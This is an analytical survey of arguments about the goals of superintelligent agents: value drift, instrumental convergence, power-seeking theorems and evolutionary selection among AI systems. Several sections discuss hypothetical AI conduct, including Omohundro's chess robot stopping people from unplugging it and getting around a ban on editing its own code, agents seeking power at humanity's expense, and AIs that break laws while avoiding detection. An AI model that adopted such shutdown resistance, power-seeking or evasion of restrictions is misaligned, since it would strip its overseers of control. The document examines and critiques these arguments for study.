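Pearce argues from experience rather than consistency. He claims that part of what agony is like is that it matters to whoever feels it. Someone who pulls a hand out of a fire doesn't first need a theory of why pain is bad. An agent that thought another being's agony didn't matter would therefore misrepresent that agony and be ignorant of a real feature of the world. On this view, a true superintelligence would have no such gap, so it would act to end suffering.

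The obvious counterexample is a sociopath, who knows that his victims suffer and doesn't care. Pearce replies that the sociopath's knowledge is incomplete. He contrasts sociopaths with people who have mirror-touch synaesthesia, who feel a stab of pain when they see someone else get hurt and so can't hurt others wantonly.

But an agent doesn't need to feel pain to know a great deal about it. An anaesthetist who has never had an operation can work out which dose will keep a patient comfortable. A machine might predict everything a suffering person would say and do, and use those predictions to manipulate them. Pearce could say that this isn't *full* understanding, but if full understanding means feeling the pain as one's own, he has made caring part of the definition, and the most powerful agents may not meet that definition. Even an agent that did feel the person's pain could stop the feeling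 by switching off its own sympathy instead of helping.

Pearce accepts part of this, saying that an unconscious machine might fill the universe with bliss or with misery and have no insight into either. He also thinks that digital computers are unconscious, so his argument is no reassurance about them and applies at most to enhanced biological minds.

Pearce finds it unclear why even a benevolent superintelligence would want humans, whom he calls "omnivorous killer apes", to survive in their present form. It might instead rebuild each person as a "blissful smart angel". A perfectly moral successor could therefore override the wishes of someone who would rather stay human.

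### When a goal's own terms break down

Greater intelligence could also disturb a goal without replacing it with a better one. In *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2014), the physicist Max Tegmark points out that people state goals in terms of their current picture of the world, which a smarter agent may discover is wrong. If programmers told an AI to maximise the number of people whose souls go to heaven, it might begin by encouraging compassion and church attendance, then reach a complete scientific understanding of human consciousness and find that there are no souls.

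What the agent does next depends on how certain it is that souls don't exist, but the discovery doesn't give it a better goal either way. Suppose it assigns a probability *p* to the existence of souls. A campaign that would save a million souls if they exist has an expected value of 1,000,000*p*, and one that would save a thousand has an expected value of 1,000*p*. The first is a thousand times better for any *p* above zero, so an agent with any remaining doubt would keep filling churches as before. If *p* is exactly zero, every action has an expected value of zero, and the goal gives the agent no reason to choose one over another.

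"Souls" is an easy case, because the word turns out to refer to nothing. A word like "people" could turn out to refer to several things. An agent might want as many people as possible, while its best theory describes only particles and the patterns they form. It would have to decide which patterns count as people, and so whether to leave 8 billion humans alone or replace them with 10 trillion identical copies of one emulation.

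| What counts as a person (invented example) | Keep the humans | Run the copies |
|---|---|---|
| A living human body | 8 billion | 0 |
| A distinct character and set of memories | 8 billion | 1 |
| Any running human mind, copies included | 8 billion | 10 trillion |

Until somebody could copy minds, all three definitions gave the same answer, so the agent would not have learned from its training which one its makers meant. Knowing more physics doesn't help it choose, because all three definitions are consistent with the same facts about where every particle is.

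Being unsure doesn't make the agent cautious either. If it gives the last definition a probability of only 1% and averages the counts, the copies count as about 100 billion people and the humans as 8 billion. It would then replace all the humans, despite being 99% confident that this was a disaster by the standard it had been given. A different rule for handling uncertainty could avoid this result, but someone would have to choose that rule.

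Bostrom mentions in a footnote that an agent might carry its goal over into its new concepts, and people do this fairly often. Eighteenth-century chemists thought heat was a fluid, and people still wanted warm houses after physicists gave up that idea. Petersen's account of coherence allows for the same kind of change, since an agent that stops believing in a substance has to drop any plan to make paper clips from it. Carrying a goal over is easy when the new theory contains one obvious replacement for the old idea but hard when it contains several, and a powerful agent would create more of the unusual cases in which those replacements give different results.

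Tegmark goes further and says that a well-defined goal would specify how every particle in the universe should be arranged at the end of time. This is too strict, because a goal can rank outcomes by one feature, such as the number of paper clips, and ignore everything else. But he is right that the goals safest from this problem are purely physical ones, such as maximising entropy, and that none of them gives humans a special place.

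Tegmark also suspects that an agent that understood itself might come to find its goal banal. Evolution shaped people to pass on their genes, and people who know this still use contraceptives. But as Tegmark says, people feel loyal only to their own preferences and not to the genetic goal behind them. They never had that goal, so they haven't abandoned it. The comparison is better evidence that a process of selection can produce agents with goals quite different from the one it selects for. An AI's makers could likewise end up with an agent whose goals differ from the one they trained it for.

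### Would upgraded humans keep human aims?

Emulated and enhanced humans would at least begin with human goals, and Chalmers expects them to keep the basic values of the people they came from. These values are flawed, but people understand their flaws better than they would understand an alien machine's.

The same basic value can still lead to different behaviour in a new situation. For example, Chalmers suggests that self-preservation might lead emulations to value emulations more than biological people do. Bostrom warns that copying or enhancing a brain could also accidentally damage its values.

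Upgraded humans could also change their values on purpose. Pearce expects and hopes that people who edit their own genes will rewrite their moods and motivation along with their intelligence. In his view, the greatest danger to the future is human nature as it is now, since humans killed more than 100 million of one another in the twentieth century. But values are hard to edit one at a time. Pearce notes that raising people's levels of oxytocin, a hormone linked to trust, could leave them open to exploitation. It could also make them less friendly to outsiders, because oxytocin strengthens bonds within a group.

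We might expect people to refuse any upgrade that threatened what they care about. Tegmark asks whether anyone would accept an IQ-raising implant if they knew it would make them want to kill their loved ones. Bostrom's general reason for refusing is that an agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if its future self still shares them.

Yet people sometimes choose to change what they want. Bostrom's example is someone who isn't fond of children but decides to have one, expecting to love it for its own sake. The person may want to become someone who cares in that way, or may want the experience of being a parent and accept the change as part of it.

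People's own goals also conflict, and Bostrom suggests that some people would change theirs to reduce the conflict. For example, someone might want both to be a loyal friend and to win at any cost. An upgrade that made this person more consistent would have to favour one goal over the other. Two copies of the same person could make opposite choices, and each could fairly claim to have stayed true to the original.

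Refusing bad upgrades also gives little protection against gradual change, because the person judging each upgrade has already been changed by the previous ones. Suppose that every upgrade keeps 95% of someone's current values and replaces the rest with new ones that seem better at the time. After twenty upgrades, only about 36% of the original values would remain (0.95²⁰). Values can't really be counted this way, but the example shows how a person could approve of every upgrade and still end up with values they would have rejected at the start.

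This need not be a loss. Adults don't usually regret outgrowing the goals they had at six, and Petersen observes that when Scrooge comes to prefer warm company to money, readers think he is better for it. But the people who judge such changes usually already hold the later values. An upgraded mind that no longer cared about ordinary people might see its old concern for them as a childish phase.

*Infusing Advanced AGIs with Human-Like Value Systems* also proposes a "Value Evolution Thesis", which predicts that an AI that starts with human-like values and repeatedly modifies itself will end up in roughly the same future states as humans who keep raising their own intelligence. Nobody can test this yet. If it is true, a human origin matters mainly because it supplies human values at the start. An AI that somehow acquired the same values would do about as well, and its values would drift about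 as far.

At least early on, an upgraded human is more likely to care about people than an AI whose goals nobody has checked. But neither intelligence nor human origin determines what an agent will eventually want, so anyone forecasting its behaviour has to explain where its goals come from and what keeps them from changing.

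## Why might agents with different goals seek the same resources?

Someone who wants to cure malaria and someone who wants to build a giant statue could both use a million dollars. Similarly, agents with very different final goals might all try to stay in operation, become more capable and acquire resources. Bostrom calls this the instrumental convergence thesis. As the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow points out, Bostrom thinks we can guess some of the means a superintelligence would use, even though he warns against guessing its final goals.

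### The chess robot

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made an early version of the argument in 2007. *The Basic AI Drives* argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have several "drives" unless someone explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom finds the word misleading because it suggests an urge, whereas most adults have good instrumental reasons to file a tax return without feeling any urge to do it.

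The standard example, which Omohundro (2009) presented in *AGI-08 Talk*, is a robot whose only goal is to win chess games. It can't win any more games if someone unplugs it, so it has a reason to stop them. Nothing in its utility function penalizes hurting that person.

The robot also has a reason to improve itself. Finding a better search algorithm takes effort once and helps in every later game. Its makers could forbid it to edit its own code, but Omohundro expects it to look for a way around the ban. For example, it might build a second program to do the computing it isn't allowed to do itself.

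Finally, the robot could use faster computers, and money for chess books and tutors. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) adds that it would want these things early, because it could then use them for longer and keep others from taking them. It would also keep copies of itself in different places, since a fire or flood usually destroys only one. But it would protect the original, because it could be more certain of its own devotion to chess than of a copy's.

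### What the argument assumes

Bostrom's argument for self-preservation applies only to agents whose goals extend some way into the future and that could still advance those goals if they were around. A robot that only wants to win today's match has no reason to resist if its owner unplugs it tonight. The argument also doesn't require attachment to a particular machine, so a program that could leave an exact duplicate behind might not resist being deleted.

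The robot must also be able to plan for events outside the game. An ordinary chess program considers only moves on the board, so it can't work out that a flat battery would make it lose. Bostrom expects the thesis to be more reliable for more intelligent agents, because they are more likely to notice what would help them.

Even when cognitive enhancement would help an agent, it may not be worth the resources it takes. The larva of the sea squirt, a small marine animal, swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself for life and digests part of its own brain, which it now needs less. An agent with reliable expert advisers might likewise see little point in becoming cleverer. Bostrom thinks cognitive enhancement would be most valuable to an agent with nearly unlimited ambitions and a chance of becoming the first superintelligence.

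Bostrom gives two reasons why an agent with modest goals might still want large amounts of resources. An agent told to make exactly 32 paper clips could never be completely certain that it had succeeded, so it might keep acquiring equipment to count and inspect them again. And an agent that cared only about its home planet could use the rest of the galaxy for defences, or for computers to work out how best to run the planet. Expansion could require few resources at the start, because a single spacecraft able to copy itself from local materials could begin a process that reached most of the accessible universe.

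Impatience would not necessarily stop this process. Suppose a spacecraft takes a century to bring in resources worth a million times those used to launch it. If the agent values everything 10% less for each year of delay, the resources gained are worth about 27 times those used, as judged at launch (1,000,000 × 0.9¹⁰⁰). At 20% a year, they are worth only about 0.0002 times as much. The launch date doesn't affect this comparison, because waiting reduces the present value of the resources used and gained by the same factor. A moderately patient agent would therefore keep launching spacecraft as long as such opportunities remained, while a very impatient one would never start.

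The most important assumption is that none of the agent's other goals would stop it from seeking resources. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad observes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. He distinguishes three claims that are easy to confuse: that power is useful for most goals, that most agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it far enough to permanently disempower humanity. The chess robot supports the last claim only because chess is its only goal. Omohundro partly agrees, since he proposes giving AI systems cooperative goals and backing those goals with laws.

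### One end state against three

Several researchers have tried to turn the informal argument into mathematics. To see the basic idea, imagine an agent in a hallway who will pick a room and stay there for good. The left door leads to room A, and the right door leads to a passage with rooms B, C and D.

We know nothing about the agent's goals, so we treat the values it gives the four rooms as independent draws from the same continuous distribution. Each room is then equally likely to be its favourite. Three of the four rooms are behind the right door, so the probability that its favourite is there is 3/4.

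Swapping values gives the same answer. Suppose the agent values A at 10, B at 7, C at 4 and D at 1, so it goes left. If we exchange A's value with that of B, C or D, we get three other agents, all of which go right. Of the 24 ways to assign these four values to the rooms, six send the agent left and 18 send it right. This version assumes that all assignments are equally likely, but not that the values are independent.

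*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves theorems of this kind for agents that move between a finite number of states and collect a reward in each. It measures a state's power by how well the agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions. If room values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, being forced into A is worth 0.5 on average, while choosing the best of B, C and D is worth 0.75.

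In such models, shutdown is usually a single state that the agent can never leave, like room A, while an agent that stays on can still reach many other end states. Most reward functions therefore favour avoiding shutdown. Similarly, most ways of assigning rewards to the states of Pac-Man favour staying alive, even if they ignore the game's own scoring.

How far ahead an agent looks also affects its choice. If the spaces just inside the two doors have values too, drawn in the same way, an agent that cares only about its next step compares those two spaces and is equally likely to go either way. An agent that cares only about its average reward over an endless future compares only the rooms, so it goes right with probability 3/4. Turner and colleagues' most widely applicable results are about this second kind of agent.

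Real agents don't find the best possible plan, but *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that they don't have to in order to tend to seek power. It is enough that an agent is "retargetable", meaning that changing its settings, such as its reward function, can redirect it from one outcome to several others. The main example is the video game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player collects keys, swords, torches and amulets. The first room contains only a key. If the agent's reward depends on what it is carrying at the end, valuing keys favours staying in that room, while valuing swords, torches or amulets favours leaving. Of the ways to reassign the values among the items, at least three times as many favour leaving as staying.

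This only applies to an agent that can leave. DQN, an early game-playing algorithm, never reached the key, so changing a sword's value would not have changed its behavior. Turner and Tadepalli infer that better training methods will make agents more retargetable and so strengthen the tendency to seek power. They also suggest that perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it best for Pac-Man to die immediately.

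A probability like 3/4 does not measure how much an agent would give up for more options. Suppose room values are again spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the agent loses some value, measured on the same scale, by going right.

| Price of going right | Chance that the agent goes right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 75% |
| 0.1 | 65% |
| 0.25 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 27% |

If going through the right door lowered an agent's payoff by 0.5, about half of all agents would avoid it, even with a million rooms behind it, because half of them value A at more than 0.5. Taking power from humans would probably be risky and require many resources, so the argument also needs a reason to think the gain would be very large.

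### What the counting leaves out

Thorstad's best objection is a thought experiment that replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can move around in but never leave. In each state, the agent does something like counting sheep. If Dreamland had ten end states and the right door still led to three rooms, counting end states would give a 10/13 chance, or about 77%, that the agent's favourite is in Dreamland. If Dreamland were big enough, nearly every agent would choose to enter it.

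If this worked, it would be an implausibly easy way to make AI safe. But a sensible agent would value all the sheep-counting states about equally, because they are much the same. The number of states is then a poor predictor of where the agent will go, and Thorstad argues that this also undermines the original argument about shutdown.

He is right that a count of states proves little by itself, because the result depends on how finely someone divides them. The case for resources is stronger than the case for extra rooms, since energy and computing power let an agent bring about outcomes that really differ. But the theorems don't establish that case. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that patient agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others. They also acknowledge that designers try to specify good reward functions rather than choosing them at random.

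An agent that wants to keep its options open might even have reason not to disempower humans. Thorstad cites an argument by Gallow that disempowering them could reduce the agent's options, because it would have fewer others to interact with.

### Tarsney's decision trees

The philosopher Christian Tarsney looks for a more general version of the thesis in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* His agent moves through a decision tree, a branching diagram with finitely many steps. At some steps the agent chooses the branch, and at others chance determines it, with fixed probabilities. There are at least three possible outcomes, and every route ends in one of them. The agent always chooses the option with the highest expected utility.

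Tarsney represents complete ignorance about an agent's goals by drawing its utility function at random, subject to three conditions. Swapping utilities between outcomes must not change an assignment's probability. No range of possible utility functions may have zero probability. And the agent must almost certainly value some outcomes more than others.

At each point in the tree, the agent can bring about a range of lotteries, or probability distributions over outcomes. For Tarsney, having more power means having a wider range. He makes this precise in four ways and, for each, proves what a random agent would do when choosing between two positions.

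| What the more powerful position offers | What a random agent does |
|---|---|
| Every lottery the other offers, and more | More likely than not to choose it |
| Every lottery the other offers, with room to go further in every direction | Chooses it with probability 1 |
| A matching set of lotteries over relabelled outcomes, and more | At least as likely to choose it as the other |
| A matching set over relabelled outcomes, with room to go further in every direction | More likely than not to choose it |

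Relabelling is needed for cases like the hallway, where room A is not behind the right door but has a counterpart there. For such cases, Tarsney's general result guarantees only that the agent is at least as likely to go right as left, though in the hallway it is more likely to go right.

The simpler definitions explain several familiar instrumental goals. A destroyed agent can no longer influence anything, so it has only one lottery left. If it survives, it can usually get that same lottery by doing nothing, and it has others to choose from. Free information never reduces an agent's options, because the agent can always ignore what it learns. This is close to a theorem proved by I. J. Good. Money, energy and computing power expand an agent's options in nearly every direction, and an agent would accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome for such a gain.

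But most real choices involve trade-offs, and then there may be no answer to which option gives more power. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions, by power or anything else, can predict what random agents will prefer. In a four-outcome version of his example, the agent can either rule out one outcome and leave the other three equally likely, or raise one outcome's probability to 1/2 and leave the others at 1/6 each.

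| Agent | Expected utility if it rules one out | Expected utility if it boosts one |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please (one outcome worth 0, three worth 1) | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please (one outcome worth 1, three worth 0) | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An easily pleased agent wants protection from the one outcome it would consider a disaster, while a hard-to-please agent wants a better chance of the one outcome it would consider a success. Someone who doesn't know which kind of agent it is can't predict its choice.

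The thesis is therefore most useful for predicting the behavior of agents that have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Most such agents would be strongly tempted to seek that power, unless they were already doing well or would have to give up too much in the attempt. The thesis might be of little use for prediction in a world of many rivals, where no agent could get that far and every attempt was dangerous. Bostrom similarly thinks that expansion may not be worthwhile for an agent that lacks the technology to expand with few resources, or that arrives after competitors have taken the accessible resources.

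One agent's power doesn't always come at another's expense. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that each could get any topping just by suggesting it, so all of them have absolute power over the pizza. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't give way, so an AI that shared people's aims could become very powerful without disempowering them. Tarsney's result describes what to expect if we know nothing about AI systems' goals. He doesn't claim that real systems will have random goals, and evidence about how developers train them could change the prediction.

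### Would many goals fill space with minds?

An agent that expanded might have to create more minds even if it had no interest in them. Suppose its only goal is to make as many paper clips as possible. Paper clips can't defend themselves or repair a factory. An agent that plans far ahead also has to allow for dangers it hasn't thought of, such as natural disasters or rivals with unfamiliar weapons. A fixed set of instructions would not cover them all, so the agent would need something intelligent enough to respond to surprises.

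Some of that intelligence would have to be close to the danger. Financial firms already pay to put their computers next to stock exchanges, because signals from further away arrive too late. In space, a factory four light years from headquarters would wait at least eight years for an answer to a call for help. Better technology could not remove this delay, because no signal can travel faster than light, so a single central intelligence could not protect a large territory.

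The local minds would probably diverge, because each would learn different things and carrying only the locally useful skills would save resources. A mind orbiting a dim star, for example, might need different skills from one mining asteroids. Headquarters could not settle their disagreements quickly, so they would often have to act on their own judgement. In this sense they would be individuals, even if they all wanted paper clips. Many other goals would lead to the same result, which resembles Kurzweil's hope that intelligence will spread through lifeless matter.

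People who value intelligence for its own sake may find this reassuring, but critics object that the minds might not be conscious or might have nothing like fun. They might live in constant anxiety about attack, or in torment, if that made them work better. The paper clips would also remain a problem, because the argument doesn't establish how much matter would go into minds instead.

One reply is that evolution was not directed at human happiness either, yet it produced people whose lives matter. But evolution has no designer to inspect its products and remove whatever doesn't help, whereas an agent designing its own subordinates could leave out play, friendship and anything else that took time away from making clips. It would have to keep them if they were essential to flexible thinking, but nobody knows whether they are. The argument gives more reason to expect that an expanding agent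 would create many minds, but little reason to think that their lives would be good.

Another objection is that the agent would have to keep its subordinates loyal. A mind clever enough to deal with unforeseen dangers might also change its aims unpredictably, and it would be years away from any supervisor. Omohundro's point that an agent trusts itself more than its copies applies even more strongly to copies that have adapted to different conditions.

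The risk of disloyal colonies could limit how far the agent spreads. Suppose a disloyal colony would do 1,000 times as much damage as a loyal one would do good. Founding a colony would then be worthwhile only if the chance of loyalty was above about 99.9%. An agent that could not be so confident might send simple machines that can't rebel, or stay at home.

### Expansion as a means or as an end

An agent that multiplies as a means to another goal can have a reason to stop. Suppose its goal is worth 1,000 units, it has a 10% chance of losing everything, and each backup colony uses resources worth 1 unit and cuts the remaining risk to a tenth. The first colony reduces the risk from 10% to 1%, which adds 90 units of expected value. The second adds 9 units, but a third would add only 0.9, so the agent stops at two. If each colony used resources worth only 0.01 units, the agent would stop at four.

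An agent that wanted colonies for their own sake and valued each at 2 units would keep building them as long as each new one required giving up less than 2 units, no matter how safe the agent already was.

Bostrom's agents can closely resemble this second kind. He expects resources to keep getting easier to acquire as technology improves. If the effort required falls as fast as the benefits do, even an agent that cares only about safety might never stop acquiring more. The 32-paper-clip agent keeps checking its work only because it has no better use for its resources. A small penalty for each check, or a rule that 99.9% certainty is enough, would let it stop.

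The two kinds of agent might be hard to tell apart at first, since both would build spacecraft and occupy new territory. They would differ more in how they treated their copies. An agent that used copies as tools would make only as many as the work required, and would merge or delete them when the work was done. An agent that wanted as many copies as possible would make each one as small and resource-efficient as it could while still counting it as a copy, and would never willingly delete one without replacing it.

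Instrumental convergence explains why agents with many different goals might multiply for a time, since copies could help them achieve those goals. It does not imply that they would value copies as ends in themselves, although selection could favour agents that do.

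## Does competition favour agents that multiply, and can others hold out?

Natural selection could fill the future with agents that multiply, even if nobody designed them to and none of them initially wanted to. Selection doesn't require genes or living things. The biologist Richard Lewontin gave three conditions for it: members of a population differ, later members resemble the ones they came from, and some kinds spread faster than others.

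*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) gives web browsers as an example. Browsers had different features, each new version resembled the last, and people installed some far more than others. Chrome spread even though it had no desire to, while Internet Explorer lost so many users that Microsoft retired it in 2022 in favour of Edge, which is built on the same technology as Chrome.

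Biologists describe the process with the Price equation. If copies are exact, it gives

change in average *z* = Cov(*w*, *z*) / average *w*,

where *z* is some trait, *w* is the number of copies an agent leaves, and Cov is the covariance, which measures how far the two rise and fall together. Suppose half the programs on a network grab spare computing power (*z* = 1) and half don't (*z* = 0). Each grabber leaves two copies when it shuts down, and each of the others leaves one. The covariance is 0.25 and the average *w* is 1.5, so the share of grabbers rises by 1/6 in one generation, from a half to two-thirds. If all the programs were alike, or all left the same number of copies, the covariance would be zero and nothing would change. A further term in the full equation allows for copies that differ from their originals.

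### Would software minds come to want resources?

Hutter imagines a society of software minds with many different goals, competing for limited computing power. Minds that want computing power for its own sake would tend to get more of it than minds that want something else, so they would spread while the others perished, until most of the society consisted of minds whose goal is to compete for resources. Building more computers wouldn't end the struggle, because the minds would soon use those up too. They would limit their hostility only when it suited them, much as countries have largely replaced war with trade because modern weapons make most wars a loss for both sides. Hutter expects such a world to be neither heaven nor hell, since the winners would enjoy the fight and the losers would hate it.

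A mind could also satisfy this desire by growing instead of multiplying. A single mind that hoarded half the world's computers would be the dominant power by share of computers, even if it were only one individual among millions. Competition for resources favours agents that multiply only if the winners use what they win to make more agents like themselves.

Hendrycks, who works at the Center for AI Safety, applies the argument to commercial AI. Companies adapt AI systems to different jobs, so the systems vary. They build new systems from old ones or imitate a competitor's, so traits persist. They also copy the systems that do well and drop the rest. He expects the most influential systems to become selfish, meaning that their behaviour spreads their own information at the expense of others, whatever they intend. Male lions that kill rivals' cubs are selfish in this sense, because the cubs'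 mothers become ready to mate sooner and the killers leave more offspring.

In one of Hendrycks's examples, a company could tell its AI either never to break the law or only to avoid getting caught. The second AI has more options and will sometimes do better, so competitors may feel pressure to copy it. He concludes that it isn't enough for some developers to build well-behaved AI if others can outcompete them with less scrupulous AI. Change could also come quickly, because an AI generation might eventually take minutes, compared with decades for a human one.

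The example works only if the second AI is good at judging what it can get away with. A company whose AI commits fraud may lose its customers or its licence, so stronger courts and regulators would make honesty more competitive. Hendrycks would accept this, since he proposes institutions that reward cooperation as one remedy.

### Breeding is different from running wild

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that Hendrycks overlooks who controls reproduction. Wolves evolved without a breeder, but people chose which dogs to breed and often preferred the gentle ones. Both processes meet Lewontin's conditions, but they produced very different animals. Boudry and Friederich think AI systems are selected the way dogs were, because companies, customers and regulators mostly want them to be helpful and obedient.

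In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry answers a recent objection from the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels. They point out that breeders usually selected animals for traits like fur or milk, which have little to do with how easy the animals are to control, whereas people select AI for cognitive ability, the trait that lets humans control other species. Boudry replies that chess programs have become far better than any human without becoming harder to control. He also thinks that thousands of users with different tastes are still breeders, as medieval farmers were.

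The chess comparison is weak because chess programs can't plan for anything outside the game. Breeders can also select only for traits they can see. Hendrycks notes that a system may spread because it merely appears useful, and buyers who can't tell the difference will choose systems that appear useful whether or not they are.

In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry agrees that selection without a breeder would be dangerous. He calls it a proven way of producing selfish and aggressive creatures, in software as well as in biology, whereas he says the argument from instrumental convergence rests on contested assumptions. He thinks AI systems that copy themselves freely will probably appear eventually, through accident or malice. Müller and his colleagues add that any imperfect attempt to wipe them out would favour the ones best at evading it, as antibiotics favour resistant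 bacteria. Boudry expects a long arms race, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, in which neither side wins permanently.

### Why human motives no longer fit

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) argues against trusting evolution to keep producing things people value. Evolution has produced consciousness, language and science, but this record is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose life died out early on 99.9% of the planets where it arose. Everyone able to think about the question would still live on a planet where it survived, and would see a long history of progress.

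People today don't behave as selection would favour. Few men, for example, donate to as many sperm banks as will accept them, though this would give them more children. Contraception has widened this mismatch, which Bostrom calls an evolutionary disequilibrium. If technology and society stopped changing, he would expect people to evolve a direct desire for offspring or a strong dislike of birth control. Culture could have the same effect sooner. The Hutterites, a religious community that rejects birth control, averaged nine children per woman in the mid-twentieth century.

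Biology also slows population growth, since a couple can have only about one child a year and each child takes years to grow up. Emulations and AIs would face neither delay, and Bostrom thinks their numbers could double within days.

Average income can rise only while the economy grows faster than the population. The economy has done so over the last two centuries, although the economist Thomas Malthus predicted that population growth would keep workers poor. Bostrom attributes this to people's limited desire for children and the slowness of human reproduction. Without these two limits, income would fall until most agents had barely enough to survive, as wages do in Hanson's economy of emulations. A government that guaranteed every copy an income while letting anyone make copies would soon go bankrupt.

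Expanding into space wouldn't solve the problem. Bostrom notes that even if settlers spread in every direction at the speed of light, their resources would grow only in proportion to a power of the time elapsed, while their numbers could grow exponentially. If each copy needed one kilogram of hardware and the population doubled every ten days, a single copy's descendants would need about as much ordinary matter as the observable universe contains after 177 doublings. By then, less than five years would have passed, and settlers travelling at the speed of light would be only slightly beyond the nearest star.

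### Two bad outcomes

In the scenario Bostrom calls the "Mindless Outsourcers", emulated people begin by outsourcing small parts of their thinking. Someone who can rent an arithmetic module doesn't need to know arithmetic. Other modules could find the right words, and an "executive" module could scan a person's goals and manage their affairs. Modules that follow a common standard work well with others, which encourages more standardisation. People who insist on doing their own thinking are like hobbyists who knit their own cardigans, and they gradually lose out.

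The society that remains might be extremely intelligent and productive but contain no conscious minds. Bostrom's later book, *Superintelligence*, compares such a society to "a Disneyland with no children" (quoted in *Growing Children For Bostrom's Disneyland*, 2014). For him, the disaster would be that nobody was left to benefit from the wealth. He doesn't object to machines replacing biological humans, because he thinks a mind on silicon could matter just as much.

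In the "All-Work-And-No-Fun" scenario, the workers stay conscious but give up everything people enjoy for its own sake, such as jokes, love, sport and music. People enjoy these things because such tastes helped our ancestors survive, but future conditions might instead favour non-stop drudgery that makes tiny improvements in some measure of output.

Sotala's *Technology will destroy human nature* illustrates both scenarios with a 1967 experiment. The biologist Sol Spiegelman put a strand of viral RNA in a dish with the raw materials it needed to copy itself, then repeatedly moved some of the copies to a fresh dish. The strands no longer had to infect anything or make a protective coat, so shorter ones that copied faster took over. After 74 generations, the RNA had shrunk from 4,500 bases to 220.

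Spiegelman's experiment shows how quickly selection can remove what isn't needed, but his RNA molecules needed to do almost nothing to survive. Competing in an economy takes much more, and no one knows whether it requires consciousness or play. Bostrom allows that abilities might work best in roughly human-sized bundles, if a language module has to fit closely with a mathematics module. He claims only that we have no strong reason to count on this.

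Competition has spread a worse way of life before, and Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* gives the rise of agriculture as an example. Early farmers were sicker and less well nourished than hunter-gatherers, but they got more food from each piece of land, so they outnumbered hunter-gatherers when the two fought over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming, until nearly everyone lived in a way that few would have chosen.

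Assadi also explains why this can seem remote today. New technologies arrive so quickly that selection has no time to spread the customs best suited to older technologies. If progress eventually slows, competition could continue under the same conditions for a very long time.

### Could showing off preserve art and humour?

Some things people value may have survived *because* they are wasteful. A peacock with a huge tail shows he is healthy enough to carry it, and a sick bird can't fake this. Poetry, dancing and expensive parties may similarly advertise a person's mental ability or wealth. If future agents also needed to prove their abilities, they might keep something like art.

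Bostrom is doubtful for three reasons. Many displays in nature are for attracting mates, and software doesn't need mates to reproduce. Future agents could also prove their qualities using fewer resources by letting an auditor inspect them, just as a bank now checks an applicant's accounts instead of judging their wealth by their watch. And some displays aren't worth preserving, such as the ceremonies in which rival Kwakiutl chiefs in the Pacific Northwest publicly destroyed their own wealth.

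In a more hopeful keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop in December 2025, Beren Millidge argued that human values aren't arbitrary, because they evolved through the same Malthusian competition that produced the complexity of life. So competition can produce creatures that love and make friends. But those creatures couldn't copy themselves, inspect one another's minds or cut out parts of their own, and competition between agents that can do all three might have quite different results.

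### From birth rates to shares of energy

A small difference in copying speed is enough to change a population completely. Suppose lineage A doubles every 10 days and starts with 1% of a population, while lineage B doubles every 11 days and starts with 99%. After *t* days, the ratio of A to B is

(1/99) × 2^(*t*/10 − *t*/11) = (1/99) × 2^(*t*/110),

so it doubles every 110 days.

| Day | A's share of the copies |
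|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 365 | 9% |
| 730 | 50% |
| 1,095 | 91% |
| 1,460 | 99% |

B never shrinks. It keeps doubling every 11 days and still ends up as 1% of the population.

But neither lineage could grow like this for two years. Suppose they start with a million copies between them, and each copy uses 20 watts, about as much as a human brain. By day 362 they would need as much power as all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and A would still have only 9% of the copies.

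Each lineage's share then depends on who replaces the machines that wear out. Suppose every machine needs replacing once every ten years. If each lineage replaces its own machines, A stays at 9%. If a vacant place goes to whoever fills it first, the ratio of A to B rises by about 10% with each round of replacements, and A needs around 24 rounds, or 240 years, to catch up with B. Once resources run short, the rules of ownership therefore matter more than the speed of copying. Numbers also become a poor guide to influence, because a lineage that halves the power each copy uses can double its numbers without using more energy in total.

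Bostrom says an agent could lose such a contest either by losing its resources and dying out, or by keeping what it has while its share of a growing total shrinks towards zero. He considers the second outcome a disaster too, because the fast copiers would use up matter and energy that could have supported better lives.

### Burning the cosmic commons

Ownership is hardest to enforce where nobody has arrived yet. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) models a wave of colonists spreading through space. Their spacecraft, called "seeds", land at "oases" such as stars, where they use local resources to build and send out more seeds. An empty oasis belongs to whoever gets there first. The colonists' goals differ or can change, and each colony makes its own decisions. Over time, slower colonists fall behind, leaving those with the highest average speed at the front.

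They can't afford to spend anything on other aims. The expected number of successful new colonies from each old one at the front is

*G* = *R* / (*C* × *A*),

where *R* is the resources available for launching seeds, *C* is the cost of each seed, and *A* is the number of launches needed for one seed to survive the journey. If *G* were above 1, a lineage could leave a little earlier, before it had built so many seeds, and still maintain its numbers as it pulled ahead. Competition therefore pushes *G* down to 1. A colony might turn a whole planet into a million seeds and expect only one of them to found another colony.

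Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the thick trunks. The colonists would use up whatever supports rapid growth and ignore resources that take a long time to exploit. Those left behind would hurry after the colonisation front if they kept their ancestors' preferences, and would have little interest in building a lasting civilisation.

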